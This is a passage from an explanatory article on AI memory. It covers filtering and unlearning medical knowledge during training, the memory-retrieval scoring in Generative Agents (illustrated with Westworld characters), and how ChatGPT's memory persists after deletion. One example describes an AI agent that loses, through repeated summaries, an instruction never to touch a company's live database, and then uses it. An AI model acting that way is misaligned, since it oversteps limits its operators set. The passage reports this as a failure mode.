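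Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although one might expect a model that knows no medicine to be bad at recognizing them.

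In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during training. They removed medical documents from the training set, but after every 50 ordinary steps they used some of the removed documents for one step of gradient ascent. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method, with about 1 billion weights | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
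|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2,090,000 |

Suppression during training made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering documents alone, but filtering alone gave very little protection. The researchers trained the model on about 20 billion tokens. Even against the best method, an attacker needed only about 0.01% as much text to retrain it.

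These small numbers don't necessarily contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose models resisted retraining for 300 million tokens, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve partly because the model picks up their style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts. After a longer period of retraining, Glarou and Jaggi's model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the one with document filtering alone.

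In both 2026 studies, the methods worked better as the models got larger. But the leading commercial models are far larger than any tested, so it isn't certain that the trend continues at their size.

### Characters that look up their past

External memory works differently because the records are separate from the model. The best-known early example is the virtual town that one commentator likened to *Westworld*. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) gave every character in the town a long list of its own experiences in plain English.

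The full list would not fit in the context window, so the software had to choose which memories to include. It gave each memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character last recalled the memory. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. For relevance, the software turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The software then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest among the character's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

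Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dolores had this system and only three memories when a bandit dragged her into the barn.

| Memory | Hours since last recalled | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a can in town | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Teddy coming home | 24 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.61 |
| An earlier attack in the barn | 720 | 10 | 0.8 | 2.00 |

The earlier attack happened a month ago, so it scores zero on recency, but it scores highest on both importance and relevance. If there were room for only one memory, Dolores would recall the attack.

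On an ordinary day she probably wouldn't recall the attack. If she had just dropped another can, the relevance figures might be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The can would then score 2.00 and the attack 1.00. Someone who watched her in town would see no sign of the attack, even though nothing had erased or hidden the memory.

Recalling a memory also makes it recent again. If a second bandit attacked Dolores an hour after the first, the memory of the old attack would score 3.00, the highest possible. A memory that has come back once is therefore more likely to come back again, as Maeve's memories do.

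Park and colleagues also tested how much access to memory mattered. They let the characters live in the town for two days, then interviewed them with some kinds of memory switched off. The memories were still in storage, but the characters couldn't use them, much as in the park's wipe. A character named Abigail denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv when she had no access to what she had observed, but described his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she did.

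Two or three times a day, the software drew conclusions from a character's experiences. These conclusions, called reflections, were one kind of memory, and the character's plans were another. The researchers asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability, and converted the rankings into ratings like those in chess.

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Characters with all their memories | 29.89 |
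| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| People playing the characters | 22.95 |
| Characters without any stored memories | 21.21 |

The same model became much more convincing when it could use its past. The people playing the characters were online workers, not actors or writers, so the result does not show that the software could beat a professional. The judges rated whether the answers were believable, not whether they were true.

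Some characters recalled only fragments. Tom remembered that he planned to discuss an election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure there was a party. Information from the model's weights could also get mixed up with a character's past. Yuriko said that her neighbor Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, which is by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. If a host quoted Shakespeare, its engineers would need to find out whether the line came from an old role or from general knowledge.

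The address of the project's online demonstration contains the word "reverie," but this doesn't establish a connection with Ford's update. The word is ordinary, and Park and colleagues name the video game *The Sims* as their inspiration. But Park hoped to solve a problem Ford would recognize. According to Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), he imagined game characters that remember every interaction with players instead of repeating the same few lines.

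### What remains after you delete a chat

ChatGPT now has an external memory that hundreds of millions of people can use. It began in April 2024 with saved memories, short notes ChatGPT made during a conversation, often at the user's request. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws on many past chats to decide what to remember.

Soon afterward, Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign he had not requested for Half Moon Bay, the California town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), he also describes asking it to guess where he had taken a photograph. He then realized that it could draw the answer from his earlier chats, so he had to start the experiment again.

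The sign is a fairly good real example of a reverie, because a detail from an old conversation changed how the system did an unrelated task. But ChatGPT drew on a record of Willison's life rather than its own.

In June 2026, OpenAI began releasing a more capable version of dreaming. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the new version can revise a memory as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note that the user went there. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the new one, and the score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The new system still falls well short of a host's perfect memory.

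A system that keeps summarizing its records can also lose information that nobody meant to erase. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent told on its first day never to use a company's live database directly. The instruction may survive the first summary but drop out by the third, and the agent then uses the database.

The opposite problem arises when a user wants ChatGPT to forget something. The same fact may be in a chat, a saved memory, the memory summary, a file and a connected email account. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting it from one place does not necessarily delete it from the others.

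| What the user does | What it affects | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | That conversation | A saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | That note | Past chats that mention the fact |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Future references, which become less likely | The original source |
| Deletes the summary and turns memory off | The information shown in the summary | Past chats |

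Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is looking for a new job, then deletes the chat because she shares the account with a colleague. If ChatGPT had already saved a memory of her job search, it could still mention the search the next day. If she turns memory off but keeps another chat about the search, ChatGPT may create a new memory from that chat when someone turns memory back on. To remove the information, she has to delete the saved memory, every chat that mentions the search and any other source. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

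Users can't fully check their work either. The memory summary leaves out some details, and the list of sources that may appear under an answer does not always include everything that influenced the answer.

The "Don't mention this again" setting is the most like the wipe, because it makes a memory less likely to appear without deleting its source. That may be all someone wants after a breakup, but it doesn't protect a secret well.

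Information can also move from the records into the weights. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and memories to improve its models unless the user opts out. A model is unlikely to memorize a remark from one conversation. But if it did, deleting the chat would not change the weights, and OpenAI would have to use unlearning or retrain the model to remove the remark.
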